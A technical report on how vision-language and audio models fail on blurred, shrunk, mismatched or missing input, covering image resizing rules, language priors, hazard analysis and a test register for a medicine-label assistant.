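# How multimodal AI models fail on degraded, mismatched or corrupted images and sound, and how to test for it

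## How images and sound reach a multimodal model

A multimodal AI model is a language model that accepts input other than text, such as images, video or sound. This report calls each kind of input a channel, though research papers usually call it a "modality". The most common type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. People use multimodal models to read receipts, describe street scenes and transcribe recordings. Much of this input is blurred, dim, noisy, shrunk, cut off at the edge, or inconsistent with something else in the same request.

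Research on such damage took shape in 2019, when Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich tested image classifiers on standard sets of images with graded blur, noise and other faults, the best known of which is ImageNet-C. These classifiers chose labels from a fixed list, so the worst they could do was choose a wrong one. Models that write free text can also invent content, so He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested whether models make up text when parts of an identity card, invoice or prescription are unreadable.

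### The path of a photograph

A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Poor focus or a moving hand spreads the light from one point over several neighbouring cells. In dim light, each cell collects so little light that random variation shows up as grain. A 12-megapixel phone camera turns the readings into a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. The phone then usually compresses the picture as a JPEG file. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely or drops them. This makes the file smaller, but sharp edges and small print lose quality first.

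The service that runs the model often resizes the picture next. Vendors' rules differ, and Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, found that some services shrink a large photograph while others reject it before the model receives anything. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) publishes the full procedure for one family of openly released models. It starts from a limit on the number of image tokens. A token is the unit a language model reads, and an image token stands for a small patch of the picture, in Gemma 4 a square of 48 by 48 pixels. For a limit of N tokens and a picture of height H and width W, the software computes a scaling factor

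f = √(N × 48² / (H × W)),

multiplies both sides by f, and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. The same formula enlarges a small picture, which adds pixels but no detail. For the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph it gives the following.

| | Limit of 1,120 tokens | Limit of 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture after resizing | 1,824 × 1,344 pixels | 912 × 672 pixels |
| Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 9,576 | 2,394 |
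| Image tokens | 1,064 | 266 |
| Height of a digit that was 40 pixels tall | 18 pixels | 9 pixels |

The lower limit reduces scores more on some tasks than on others. On InfographicVQA, a test with questions about posters and charts full of small print, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 92.0 at the higher limit and 82.8 at the lower one. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level problems with figures, its score fell by about one point.

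After resizing, the picture goes through the encoder, the part of the model that turns an image or a sound into lists of numbers. Gemma 4's encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into one list. The encoder's layers add information from the other patches to each list, so the list for a fragment of a letter comes to reflect the rest of the word. The encoder then merges the lists from each three-by-three block of patches into one. A connector, usually a small network, converts these merged lists into the form the language model uses for text.

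The encoder turns a blurred patch into a list of numbers the same length as the list for a sharp one, with no entry reserved for marking a patch as unreadable. The numbers indicate blur only if the encoder learned to represent it during training.

Most multimodal models follow this design of encoder, connector and language model, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). A few newer ones, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, drop the encoder and feed patches almost raw into the language model. The first 12 of that model's 48 layers seem to do an encoder's work instead. When Harwath and colleagues changed the text and pictures that accompanied a recording, the model's internal representation of the recording barely changed through those layers.

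The language model receives the image tokens and the question as a single sequence. Text tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries in Gemma 4. The model computes a probability for every entry as the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training for models of this type scores only the text the model writes, not the image tokens. A correct next word therefore gets the same score whether the model based it on the picture or on the wording of the question.

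An image's influence also moves from the image tokens to the text tokens after them as the language model runs. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, collected questions that seven models answered correctly with a clean photograph but incorrectly with a blurred, noisy or darkened copy. They then ran the models on the damaged copy and, partway through the language model, replaced the image tokens' values with those from the clean photograph. At the earliest layer tested, this restored 92 to 100% of the correct answers. At the last layer tested, it restored at most 2%, because the damage had already spread to the text positions after the image. Replacing the values at those positions in the same layer restored nearly all the correct answers. The experiment used synthetic damage and multiple-choice questions,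 so it doesn't show whether the same happens with longer free-text answers.

### The path of a recording

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, the recording can hold only frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. A voice too loud for the converter comes out with its peaks cut flat. Echo and background noise mix with the voice before it reaches the microphone, so no later step receives the voice alone.

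Most systems next compute a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and energy shown as brightness. LFM2-Audio, a small open model described in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), records the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, taking a new window every 10 milliseconds. One second of sound becomes 100 columns of 128 numbers. The encoder shortens that sequence eightfold, so the connector passes 12.5 tokens per second to the language model. Each token covers 80 milliseconds, about the length of a short speech sound.

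A general audio model places these tokens in the same stream as the text and answers questions about them. A dedicated speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper instead has a transcript decoder, a network that writes the transcript token by token from the encoder's output and the words it has already written. Both designs end by predicting text and can produce words for sounds that never occurred.

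Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *From Attention to Semantics* that the model Audio Flamingo 3 invented a bleating goat when describing a clip of running water and people talking. They measured attention, the weight that the network gives to each part of its input as it writes a word, on 495 clips. The audio received about as much attention while the model wrote invented events as while it wrote real ones, which suggests that the model was not simply ignoring the recording and guessing.

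### The language prior

The language prior is what the model would answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge alone. A model can do well with this prior alone, even on tasks that seem purely visual. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) compared large VLMs estimating real-world sizes from single photographs with a baseline of ChatGPT 5.5 answering from text only. The VLMs beat the baseline on one collection of photographs but not on the other.

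A model's prior knowledge often helps. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on handwritten prescriptions, which usually give a drug's brand name but not its active ingredient, so the model has to supply the ingredient from what it knows about drugs. It should read every other field from the page, but the same knowledge can lead it to fill a gap that should stay empty.

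In an invented example, someone photographs a box of metformin, a diabetes drug, and asks a model what strength the tablets are. The box is labelled 850 mg, but the person's hand moved and the three digits blurred together. The drug's name, in larger type, is still legible. Suppose that from the name and the question alone, the model would favour 500 mg, another standard strength, over 850 mg by 4 to 1. A sharp photograph might supply evidence of 1,000 to 1 for 850 mg, making the combined odds 250 to 1 for the correct answer. If the blurred digits supply evidence of only 2 to 1 for 850 mg, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for 500 mg. The model answers that the tablets are 500 mg, in the same grammar and tone it would have used for the correct strength. If it always picks the likeliest token, it will give the same answer when asked again. If the box had held 500 mg tablets, the answer would have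 been correct, and the model would have seemed to have read the label successfully.

Real models follow this arithmetic fairly closely. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open VLMs a picture and a text passage that supported different answers, and measured how far each source on its own shifted the odds. They added these shifts on a logarithmic scale, with a fixed weight for each channel, and then added the prior. The sum accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. Blurring the picture moved the preference towards the passage. On document images, a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels was enough to switch one model from the picture's answer to the passage's. The prior matters most for the metformin box, but it is the part of the sum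 with the weakest support. Barua and colleagues did not vary it separately, and in one model its effect was only about half to two-thirds of what the formula assumes.

A strong prior can also override evidence that the model has received. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models gave more wrong final answers where the prior was very strong, even on items where they had correctly answered separate questions about the visual evidence. Rewording an item to weaken the prior could change the answer. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2026) similarly reports that models that accurately read real words in photographs, such as those on signs, fail when the letters form a plausible word with no meaning. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures the prior's influence on a particular model by first posing the question without the image, then counting how often the model repeats its answer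 when given an image that contradicts it.

Accuracy scores can hide the loss of visual information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model, then asked whether particular objects were in the picture. Two of the models lost only about 3% in accuracy. Accuracy fell to near chance with no image at all, so the models did need the picture. A coarse impression was apparently enough for yes-or-no questions, and the surviving tokens may have held some of what the deleted ones showed, because the encoder had already mixed information across patches. In related tests, the researchers hid the object itself and found that the probability behind a "yes" often dropped while the answer stayed the same, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

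Whether a failure is noticeable also depends on the question. Vohra and Xu tested models on random five-character codes, which a model can't complete from general knowledge, and the models rarely claimed to have read codes printed far too small. They also asked multiple-choice questions about small objects in real photographs and picked out the cases where the full picture had probably lost the needed detail. In those cases, Google's Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43 to 48% of the time and Anthropic's Claude models 5 to 9%. Vohra and Xu attribute much of the difference from the code results to format, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. A prescription also allows plausible guesses, and Somil and colleagues note that a pharmacist who receives "500" where the page said "50" can't tell from the output that it was misread.

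### Accidental damage and attack

In degraded or corrupted input, part of the signal has been lost or changed. A corruption is a change such as blur, noise or heavy compression that nobody designed to fool the model. Input is mismatched, even if it is sharp, when its size or resolution differs from the training data or when one channel disagrees with another, as when a typed note names one drug and the photograph shows a different one. In the extreme case, the input is missing because the upload failed or the microphone recorded silence. Models sometimes describe a picture that nobody supplied, an error that researchers call a mirage. A photograph can be both mismatched and degraded, since shrinking an oversized picture to fit the model destroys detail.

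An attacker, by contrast, searches for a change that will push the model towards a chosen or harmful output, and often keeps it too faint for people to notice. Accidental damage and attacks can involve the same stage of the path. Resizing erases small print by accident, and Vohra and Xu cite work showing that attackers can exploit image scaling in production systems. But accidental damage and attacks need different tests. A tester can estimate the harm from ordinary blur by averaging over many blurred photographs, whereas resistance to attack depends on the worst input that a determined person can find, so a good average is weak evidence of it.

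## Listing the ways an input can go wrong

Testing for accidental damage starts with a list of what could happen to the input. Published lists are hard to compare because their headings mix three questions:

- Where does the damage arise? It may start in the scene, in the camera or microphone, in transmission, in preprocessing such as resizing, or in the pairing of channels, as when an app attaches the wrong photograph to a question.
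- What does it do to the signal? It may shift the tone, remove fine detail, distort the geometry, leave some or all of the input absent, or make one input contradict another.
- How does the model misbehave? It may give a wrong answer, give a wrong answer with high confidence, invent content, refuse needlessly, or ignore one channel.

Faults that look alike can have different causes, and models can respond to the same fault differently. The digits on a medicine box can blur in a photograph because a hand moved, because the lens was greasy, or because the phone's software smoothed away grain. Each cause needs a different fix. Given the same blurred picture, one model may state the wrong strength while another asks for a better photograph.

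### What the published lists sort by

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 changes to images, 42 of them at three strengths and seven that are either on or off. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts 33 corruptions both by the step between scene and model at which they arise and by their visible effect. For speech, *VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 kinds of variation in spoken requests, most of them in Chinese.

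| List | Groups | What the group names describe |
|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Blur, noise, weather, digital, geometric, occlusion, colour and tone, resolution, VLM-specific, on/off | Mostly effects, but "weather" is a cause and "on/off" is a form of test |
| Li and colleagues, first sorting | Environment, camera, analogue-to-digital conversion, encoding, transmission, decoding, enhancement | Causes, in the order they occur |
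| Li and colleagues, second sorting | Blur, luminance, chrominance (colour), spatial, noise, compression, "wild" | Mostly effects, but "compression" is a process and "wild" is an origin |
| Hu and colleagues | Speaker, environment, content | Causes |

Mixed headings put similar changes in different groups. Saxena and colleagues place removing all colour under "on/off" but partial colour loss under "colour and tone". Their "resolution" group includes posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels, and solarising, which inverts the brighter tones. Neither changes the number of pixels, so an average score for "resolution" combines lost detail with altered tone.

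The double sorting in *R-Bench* avoids much of this. Blur occurs at three of its steps: when the subject moves, when the lens is out of focus, and when software smooths the picture after decoding. A tester who finds that a model handles blur badly can check which of these is common in their own service. The "wild" group, which holds five faults from the scene or the camera, including darkness and a shaking lens, is less helpful. A shaking lens smears a picture much as a moving subject does, but *R-Bench* counts only the moving subject as blur.

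*VCB Bench* puts packet loss, in which the network drops pieces of a recording, in the environment group and loudness in the speaker group. But a recording can be quiet because the person spoke softly, stood far from the microphone or had it set too low. In the content group, the recording is clear, but the speaker mispronounces a word, changes the subject or mixes Chinese with English.

None of the three lists has a category for missing images or for questions that don't match their pictures. The two image lists also barely cover problems caused by the objects themselves. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers such problems for robots, sorting difficult scenes by material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry. Its 16 sub-types include transparent objects, mirror-like reflections, and objects that extend past the edge of the picture. When the researchers edited pictures to add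 such conditions, the Qwen3.6 models' accuracy on the same questions fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, though flaws in the editing may account for some of the drop. Because real scenes often combine several of these conditions, the researchers allow more than one label per picture and record which condition dominates.

### Sorting what the model does

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies the model's errors rather than its inputs. It uses three main categories for answers about corrupted images: the model misses a prominent object, recognises the object but gets a detail wrong, or gives an answer typical of such scenes whatever the picture shows. The last category assumes a cause that the answer alone can't confirm. If a model reads a blurred "850 mg" as "500 mg", it may have misread the digits or filled them in from the language prior.

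Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for the cause by asking each question again with a black picture. They sorted 9,000 cases from nine open VLMs as follows:

- In 5.6%, the black picture barely raised the probability of statements such as "the image is completely black".
- In 18.6%, it did raise them, but the model's probabilities for its answer stayed nearly the same.
- In 28.1%, the answer probabilities changed too, yet the model still invented an answer.
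- In 47.8%, the model refused or pointed out that the picture was blank.

The exact shares depend on the cut-offs that separate small changes from large ones. Raising one cut-off from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced the invented-answer share from 35.8% to 14.7%. The method also needs the model's full token probabilities, so Hong and Quan left out closed models.

One response can fit several categories. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six cases in which three VLMs answered wrongly with confidence above 0.99, and removing the relevant part of the image barely affected the answer. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. *TRAPSBench* (2026) allows several labels for each response to an unanswerable question. One label covers a model that admits it can't tell and then answers anyway. Another covers doubt that appears in the model's reasoning but not in its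 final output, which may be all the user sees.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) call it "silent degradation" when a model gives the same answer but assigns it a lower probability, as happened when Lan and colleagues hid objects. A list of only wrong answers leaves these cases out, even though slightly more blur might change the answer.

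### How guide words find what a list of filters misses

Building a list from familiar image filters gives no way to find what is missing. Safety engineers have a procedure for this called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry. They divide a system into parts, name the properties of each part, and combine every property with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". Experts then ask what each combination could mean and what would follow from it. The general guide is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

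In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They divided the path of an image into seven parts: light sources, the medium that light passes through, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They defined a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information, and assigned each hazard to the part where it first occurs. Combining the seven parts' 52 properties with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, so the list came to 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the analysis over a year. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes a checklist of more than 1,000 entries.

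For example, applying "as well as" to an object's reflectance suggests a surface that is both shiny and dull, so glare interferes with recognition. "Close" suggests a reflecting object nearer the camera than expected, and the algorithm may mistake the reflected scene for a real one. "Spatial periodic", applied to objects' positions, suggests identical items in a regular pattern, which an algorithm may confuse with one another. These could be a row of boxes on a pharmacy shelf that differ only in strength.

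*CV-HAZOP* has no part for a question that accompanies the image, but a tester can add one. The table applies five of the *CV-HAZOP* guide words to a photograph of a medicine box and to the link between the photograph and the question. The entries are invented examples.

| Guide word | Objects in view | Photograph attached to the question |
|---|---|---|
| No | The label faces away from the camera | The upload fails and the question arrives alone |
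| As well as | A second medicine stands beside the first | An earlier photograph is still in the conversation |
| Part of | A thumb covers the strength | The app sends only a cropped preview |
| Other than | The box contains tablets from another box | The photograph shows a different medicine |
| Late | The camera fires after the user has turned the box | The photograph arrives after the model has answered |

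An image filter alters the pixels of a finished picture. It can imitate the thumb with a grey rectangle and the preview with a crop, but it can't produce most of the other entries, because they involve a different scene or a clear picture in the wrong place.

The method produces many entries that don't matter for a given task. Six experts went through the 947 entries for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two pictures. They rejected 552 as irrelevant, couldn't judge 106 from the available pictures, and kept 289. They then searched three standard sets of test pictures for the 289 hazards and found 34, 57 and 76 of them. The highest count, about a quarter of the hazards, came from road scenes in the KITTI collection. All three sets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

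Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the hazards made the task harder. They marked the affected areas in the pictures and ran six stereo algorithms. Depending on the algorithm and the set, the error rate in those areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole picture. This is evidence that the hazards the experts could find and mark made the task harder. The test could not cover hazards they failed to imagine, and the algorithms were much simpler than a VLM.

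### Triggering conditions

Road-vehicle engineers face a similar problem, because a driving system can cause an accident even when no component has broken. The International Organization for Standardization's standard 21448 addresses this problem. It defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour (ISO, 2022). The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. In the standard's example, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the braking system's inaccurate perception is the insufficiency. The standard does not cover attacks.

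The definition is useful for multimodal models because it covers the whole situation, including what the picture shows. In the metformin example, the same blur led to an error on the 850 mg box but not on a 500 mg one, so "blur" is too broad an entry. Testers can work out which boxes to photograph from a more specific entry, such as "blur that merges the digits on a box with an uncommon strength".

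ISO also distinguishes two kinds of misuse. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver uses a highway function in a town. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse or harder to prevent, as when a driver who should be supervising the car falls asleep. For a label reader, photographing the pharmacy's bag instead of the box would be direct misuse and would need its own entry. Taking a tablet without checking the answer against the box would be indirect misuse and would affect the estimate of harm for every entry.

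### A register for a medicine-label assistant

Suppose an assistant reads medicine labels from phone photographs and takes spoken questions. The hypothetical register below has a column for each of the three questions and one for the test. Every row is a "potential" condition, which is ISO's term for a condition that nobody has yet established can set off the reaction.

| Cause | Effect on the signal | Expected misbehaviour | Test that would expose it |
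|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: the hand moves while photographing an uncommon strength | Fine detail: the digits merge but the drug name stays legible | States a more common strength with high confidence | Photograph common and uncommon strengths with the same movement and compare the errors |
| Scene: a lamp reflects off a foil strip | Absence: a white patch replaces some of the words | Invents the missing words | Tilt the strip so that the patch covers the strength, then moves off it |
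| Scene: the bedroom is dim | Tone: the picture is dark but people can still read the print | Refuses needlessly | Dim the light in steps and have people read the same photographs |
| Scene: the label wraps around a bottle | Geometry and absence: letters narrow towards the edge and the rest is out of view | Presents half an instruction as the whole | Use a label where "one tablet daily" continues out of view with "for three days only" |
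| Preprocessing: the app shrinks the photograph | Fine detail: the expiry date is only a few pixels tall | Invents a date | Send the whole photograph, then a close crop of the date, and save the files that reach the model |
| Transmission: the network drops part of the spoken question | Absence: a "not" or a number disappears | Answers a different question | Cut a key word from clear recordings, then cut an unimportant word of the same length |
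| Pairing: the app attaches yesterday's photograph | Contradiction: the user asks about ibuprofen but the label says metformin | Ignores one channel and doesn't mention the conflict | Combine clear recordings with clear photographs of another medicine |
| Pairing: the upload fails | Absence: the model receives no picture | Describes a label that nobody supplied | Send the question alone, then with a black picture |

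The tester should also decide in advance what a good response would be. A refusal is an error if people can read the dark photograph, but asking for another photograph is correct if nobody can read the merged digits. Each test needs a comparison with undamaged input, because a model that also misreads the sharp label has a problem that the damage doesn't explain.

### Ranking the rows by likelihood and harm

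ISO defines risk as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Harm can be much less probable than a damaged input, because it also requires the model to misbehave and the user to act on the result.

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 photographs a month, and in 2,000 of them motion blur merges the digits of an uncommon strength. If the model states the wrong strength in 10% of those cases and half of those users act on it, 100 people a month act on a wrong strength. Suppose also that the app attaches the wrong photograph 250 times a month, and the model answers about the wrong medicine in 80% of those cases. If half of those users act on the answer, that is also 100 people a month. The two rows deserve similar attention, although the first condition is eight times as common.

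The model's error rate is unknown before testing. A cautious tester can assume that the model always fails, rank the rows on that basis, and replace the assumption with measured rates as results come in. In this example, the merged digits would start at 1,000 people a month and the wrong photograph at 125, so the tester would check the merged digits first.

Severity is harder to put a number on. Multiplying a likelihood score by a harm score, each from 1 to 5, gives a frequent nuisance the same rank as a rare poisoning. It is safer to have a pharmacist sort the rows into a few grades of harm, such as inconvenience, a missed dose, and a wrong dose or medicine, and then rank them by frequency within each grade. The dim bedroom would probably go in the lowest grade, because the user can turn on a light. It would move up if users often responded to a refusal by guessing the dose.

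Frequencies should come from real requests where possible, but a small sample can't rule out a rare condition. If none of 500 randomly chosen requests has the wrong photograph attached, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 600 cases a month in this service, more than twice the number assumed above. A condition with severe consequences should therefore stay on the list even if the sample contains no examples of it.

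The register ranks only the failures someone has thought of. ISO 21448 has separate sections for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and Zendel and colleagues planned to add entries to their checklist as systems went into operation. For the label assistant, a tester could regularly check a random sample of real requests against the actual packages and add a row for any failure the register doesn't cover.

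## Finding the smallest detail the model can see

The register for the medicine-label assistant has a row for an expiry date that is only a few pixels tall after the app shrinks the photograph. To test that row, a tester must find out how many pixels of the date reach the model and how many the model needs to read it. The tester can usually work out the first number from rules that vendors publish, but has to find the second by experiment.

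### What a service does to a large photograph

Vohra and Xu give the example of a user asking about a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel drone photograph of a car park. The table applies each service's rule to this example. OpenAI calls its squares of 32 by 32 pixels "patches".

| Service and setting | Rule | The photograph becomes | The car becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, version 4.7 and later | At most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens of 28 × 28 pixels | 2,212 × 1,659 pixels | 5.5 pixels |
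| Gemini, default | At most 1,120 tokens | 1,064 tokens, equivalent to a width of about 2,600 pixels | About 6.5 pixels |
| OpenAI's newest models, default | Full size, but no more than 30,000 patches | Rejected, because it needs 47,000 patches | Nothing arrives |
| OpenAI's newest models, "high" | At most 2,500 patches | 1,824 × 1,368 pixels | 4.6 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B, an open model | At most 16,384 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels | About 4,700 × 3,500 pixels | About 12 pixels |

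Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact procedure for Claude. The service finds the largest size with the same proportions that satisfies both limits, counting a partly filled square as a whole token. At 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, the photograph needs 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens. One more pixel of width would start an 80th column and bring the total to 4,800, over the token limit. The photograph therefore shrinks to 28% of its original width. A tester who looked only at the 2,576-pixel limit would expect the car to be 6.4 pixels wide.

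The token limit can also shrink pictures that are within the pixel limit. Older Claude models allow up to 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1,568 tokens. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the pixel limit but over the token limit, so it shrinks to 924 by 1,307.

Google's *Media resolution* lists limits of 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens for images sent to Gemini 3 and 4, but not how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu estimated the Gemini width in the table from what one of the models could read.

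The names of settings are a poor guide to what they do. According to OpenAI, the "low" setting on GPT-5.4 can use more tokens than "high". Image size limits can also change while a model is in service. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Images and vision* listed a limit of 1,536 patches for GPT-5.2, which reduced a page of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels to 1,056 by 1,408. By October the listed limit was 6,144 patches with a long side of up to 2,048 pixels, so the same page would be reduced only to 1,536 by 2,048, with letters 45% taller than in June. A test result from June might therefore not hold in October, even for a model with the same name.

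### An eye exam for models

To find the smallest detail the models could use, Vohra and Xu gave seven of them a version of an optician's letter chart. Each picture showed one of their random five-character codes in black on a small white label against plain grey. A thick red ring around the label stayed visible however small the picture became, so the models didn't have to search for the code. The characters came from a set of 22 that left out look-alikes such as O and 0. The chance of guessing a whole code was about one in five million.

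The codes came in ten sizes, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels tall, on four backgrounds of different sizes. Each combination of text size and background had 20 codes, so a model took 800 tests at each setting. Vohra and Xu fitted a curve to the share of codes the model read exactly, and defined the readable size as the capital height at which the curve crosses one half. The table gives this height in pixels of the original picture.

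| Model and setting | 1,024 × 768 | 2,048 × 1,536 | 4,096 × 3,072 | 8,000 × 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, "high" | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, "high" | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
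| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

At OpenAI's default setting, which keeps pictures at full size, Luna and Sol could still read capital letters 4 to 6 pixels tall on the third background. The service rejected the fourth background.

If text has to be larger on large backgrounds because the image is shrunk, the readable size should be about the same on every background when measured in the resized image the model receives. Haiku's four sizes in the table are nearly constant by this measure, at 4.7, 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0 pixels. Vohra and Xu formally required that text size in tokens predict the results clearly better than text size in original pixels, and that the readable sizes in tokens agree within 25% across backgrounds. Haiku met both requirements, as did Luna at "high". Sonnet and Sol came close, with spreads of 25 to 40%.

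They also tested Claude at its older, lower limits. On the two largest backgrounds, the newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so the old limits should make the readable size 1.74 times as large. On the largest background, the ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest, it was about 1.55 for both, so shrinking explains most but not all of the effect there.

The smallest letters Qwen could read grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across the three smaller backgrounds, even though the service hosting it kept those backgrounds at full size, so shrinking doesn't explain its results. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the second requirement for a different reason. The smallest letters it could read were 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest background and 0.06 of a token tall on the largest, so a Gemini token seems to carry more detail when the picture is large. Its results fit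 a model that shrinks each picture to a fixed width of roughly 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the "high" setting, whatever the token count.

Testers who repeat the exam should record each confidence rating with the answer it refers to. For 98% of the codes that were far too small to read, Sonnet and Sol answered with high confidence that the code was unreadable. A script that counted high confidence as a claim to have read the code would have wrongly reported a serious failure.

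### How many tokens an object spans

The eye exam measures printed codes, and its results in pixels depend on the size of the picture. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, use a measure that can be compared across picture sizes and services: the number of tokens an object spans along one side, which they call S. An object with a side of m pixels in the original picture has a side of m × s pixels after resizing by a factor s. If each token covers t pixels along its side, then

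S = m × s / t.

For an object that isn't square, m is the square root of its width times its height. If we treat the car in the drone photograph as a 20-pixel square, its S on Claude is 20 × 0.2765 / 28 = 0.20.

A service that shrinks a picture of W by H pixels to at most N tokens leaves at most N × t² pixels. The factor s is therefore at most t × √(N / (W × H)). Putting this into the formula for S cancels t and gives

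S ≤ m × √(N / (W × H)).

Shi and colleagues apply this to an architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, with symbols 74 pixels wide and a limit of 2,500 tokens, each 32 pixels wide. After the drawing is shrunk to fit the limit, each symbol is 74 × √(2,500 / 86,494,728) = 0.40 tokens wide, or about 13 pixels.

Solving the formula for N gives N = W × H × S² / m², the number of tokens needed for a chosen S. Raising S to 1.5 for the drawing would take roughly 35,000 tokens, about 14 times the limit. Because N grows with the square of S, doubling the token limit raises S by only 41%.

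Testers can isolate the effect of S in Gemini 3.8 by changing its token limit while keeping the picture the same. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit in two steps, recall, the share of targets in a picture that the model finds, rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then to 0.71 for targets 8 pixels wide. Across the models they tested, the S needed to find half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, and newer models generally need less. To reach 0.9 on both recall and precision, the share of reported targets that are real, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 and Gemini 4 only 0.29.

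### How much one call must search

A model can also miss objects that are large enough to see because it has too much to search and report in one call. Shi and colleagues call this amount the load, L, and estimate it roughly by the number of targets in view. They compare S to print size and L to the number of pages someone has to proofread at once.

One test of load added targets while keeping the picture size, the token count and S fixed. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. Another test cut large drawings into tiles and packed eight tiles into one picture without shrinking the symbols. GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Half of the packed pictures had at most four targets, so long lists of answers can't be the main cause. The model also had to search more lines and look-alike symbols.

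Cut-off answers didn't cause the failures with many targets either. In that experiment, 335 of 336 calls ended normally, and the longest visible answer used less than half of the space allowed.

Newer models can handle a larger load. In a similar test at S = 1.5, GPT-6.1 showed no drop with 324 targets in view. Reducing the load helps only if the load is causing the errors. Shi and colleagues studied a system that lets GPT-5.6 zoom in on parts of a drawing, changing one step at a time. Enlarging the symbols brought a significant gain, but reducing the load alone did not.

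### When splitting an image is safe

Tiling means cutting a large image into overlapping pieces and sending each one at higher magnification. It can raise S and reduce L together. Shi and colleagues proved that it can't lower the expected recall if it meets two conditions:

- No view zooms out. The model must receive each piece at least as magnified as it would have received the whole image.
- Neighbouring views overlap by at least one object, so that every object is complete in some view.

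The proof assumes that the model is monotone. This means that, on average, the model finds at least as many objects when the same view has more tokens per object, or when the view contains less of the surrounding image at the same scale.

Suppose the model finds some of the symbols in one corner of the drawing when it receives the whole sheet. Cropping to that corner at the same scale removes only other content, so by assumption the expected number of symbols found there doesn't fall. Enlarging the crop gives each symbol more tokens, so the expected number doesn't fall then either. The same argument applies to every view, and the views overlap so that each symbol appears whole in at least one of them. The expected total is therefore at least as high as with the whole sheet.

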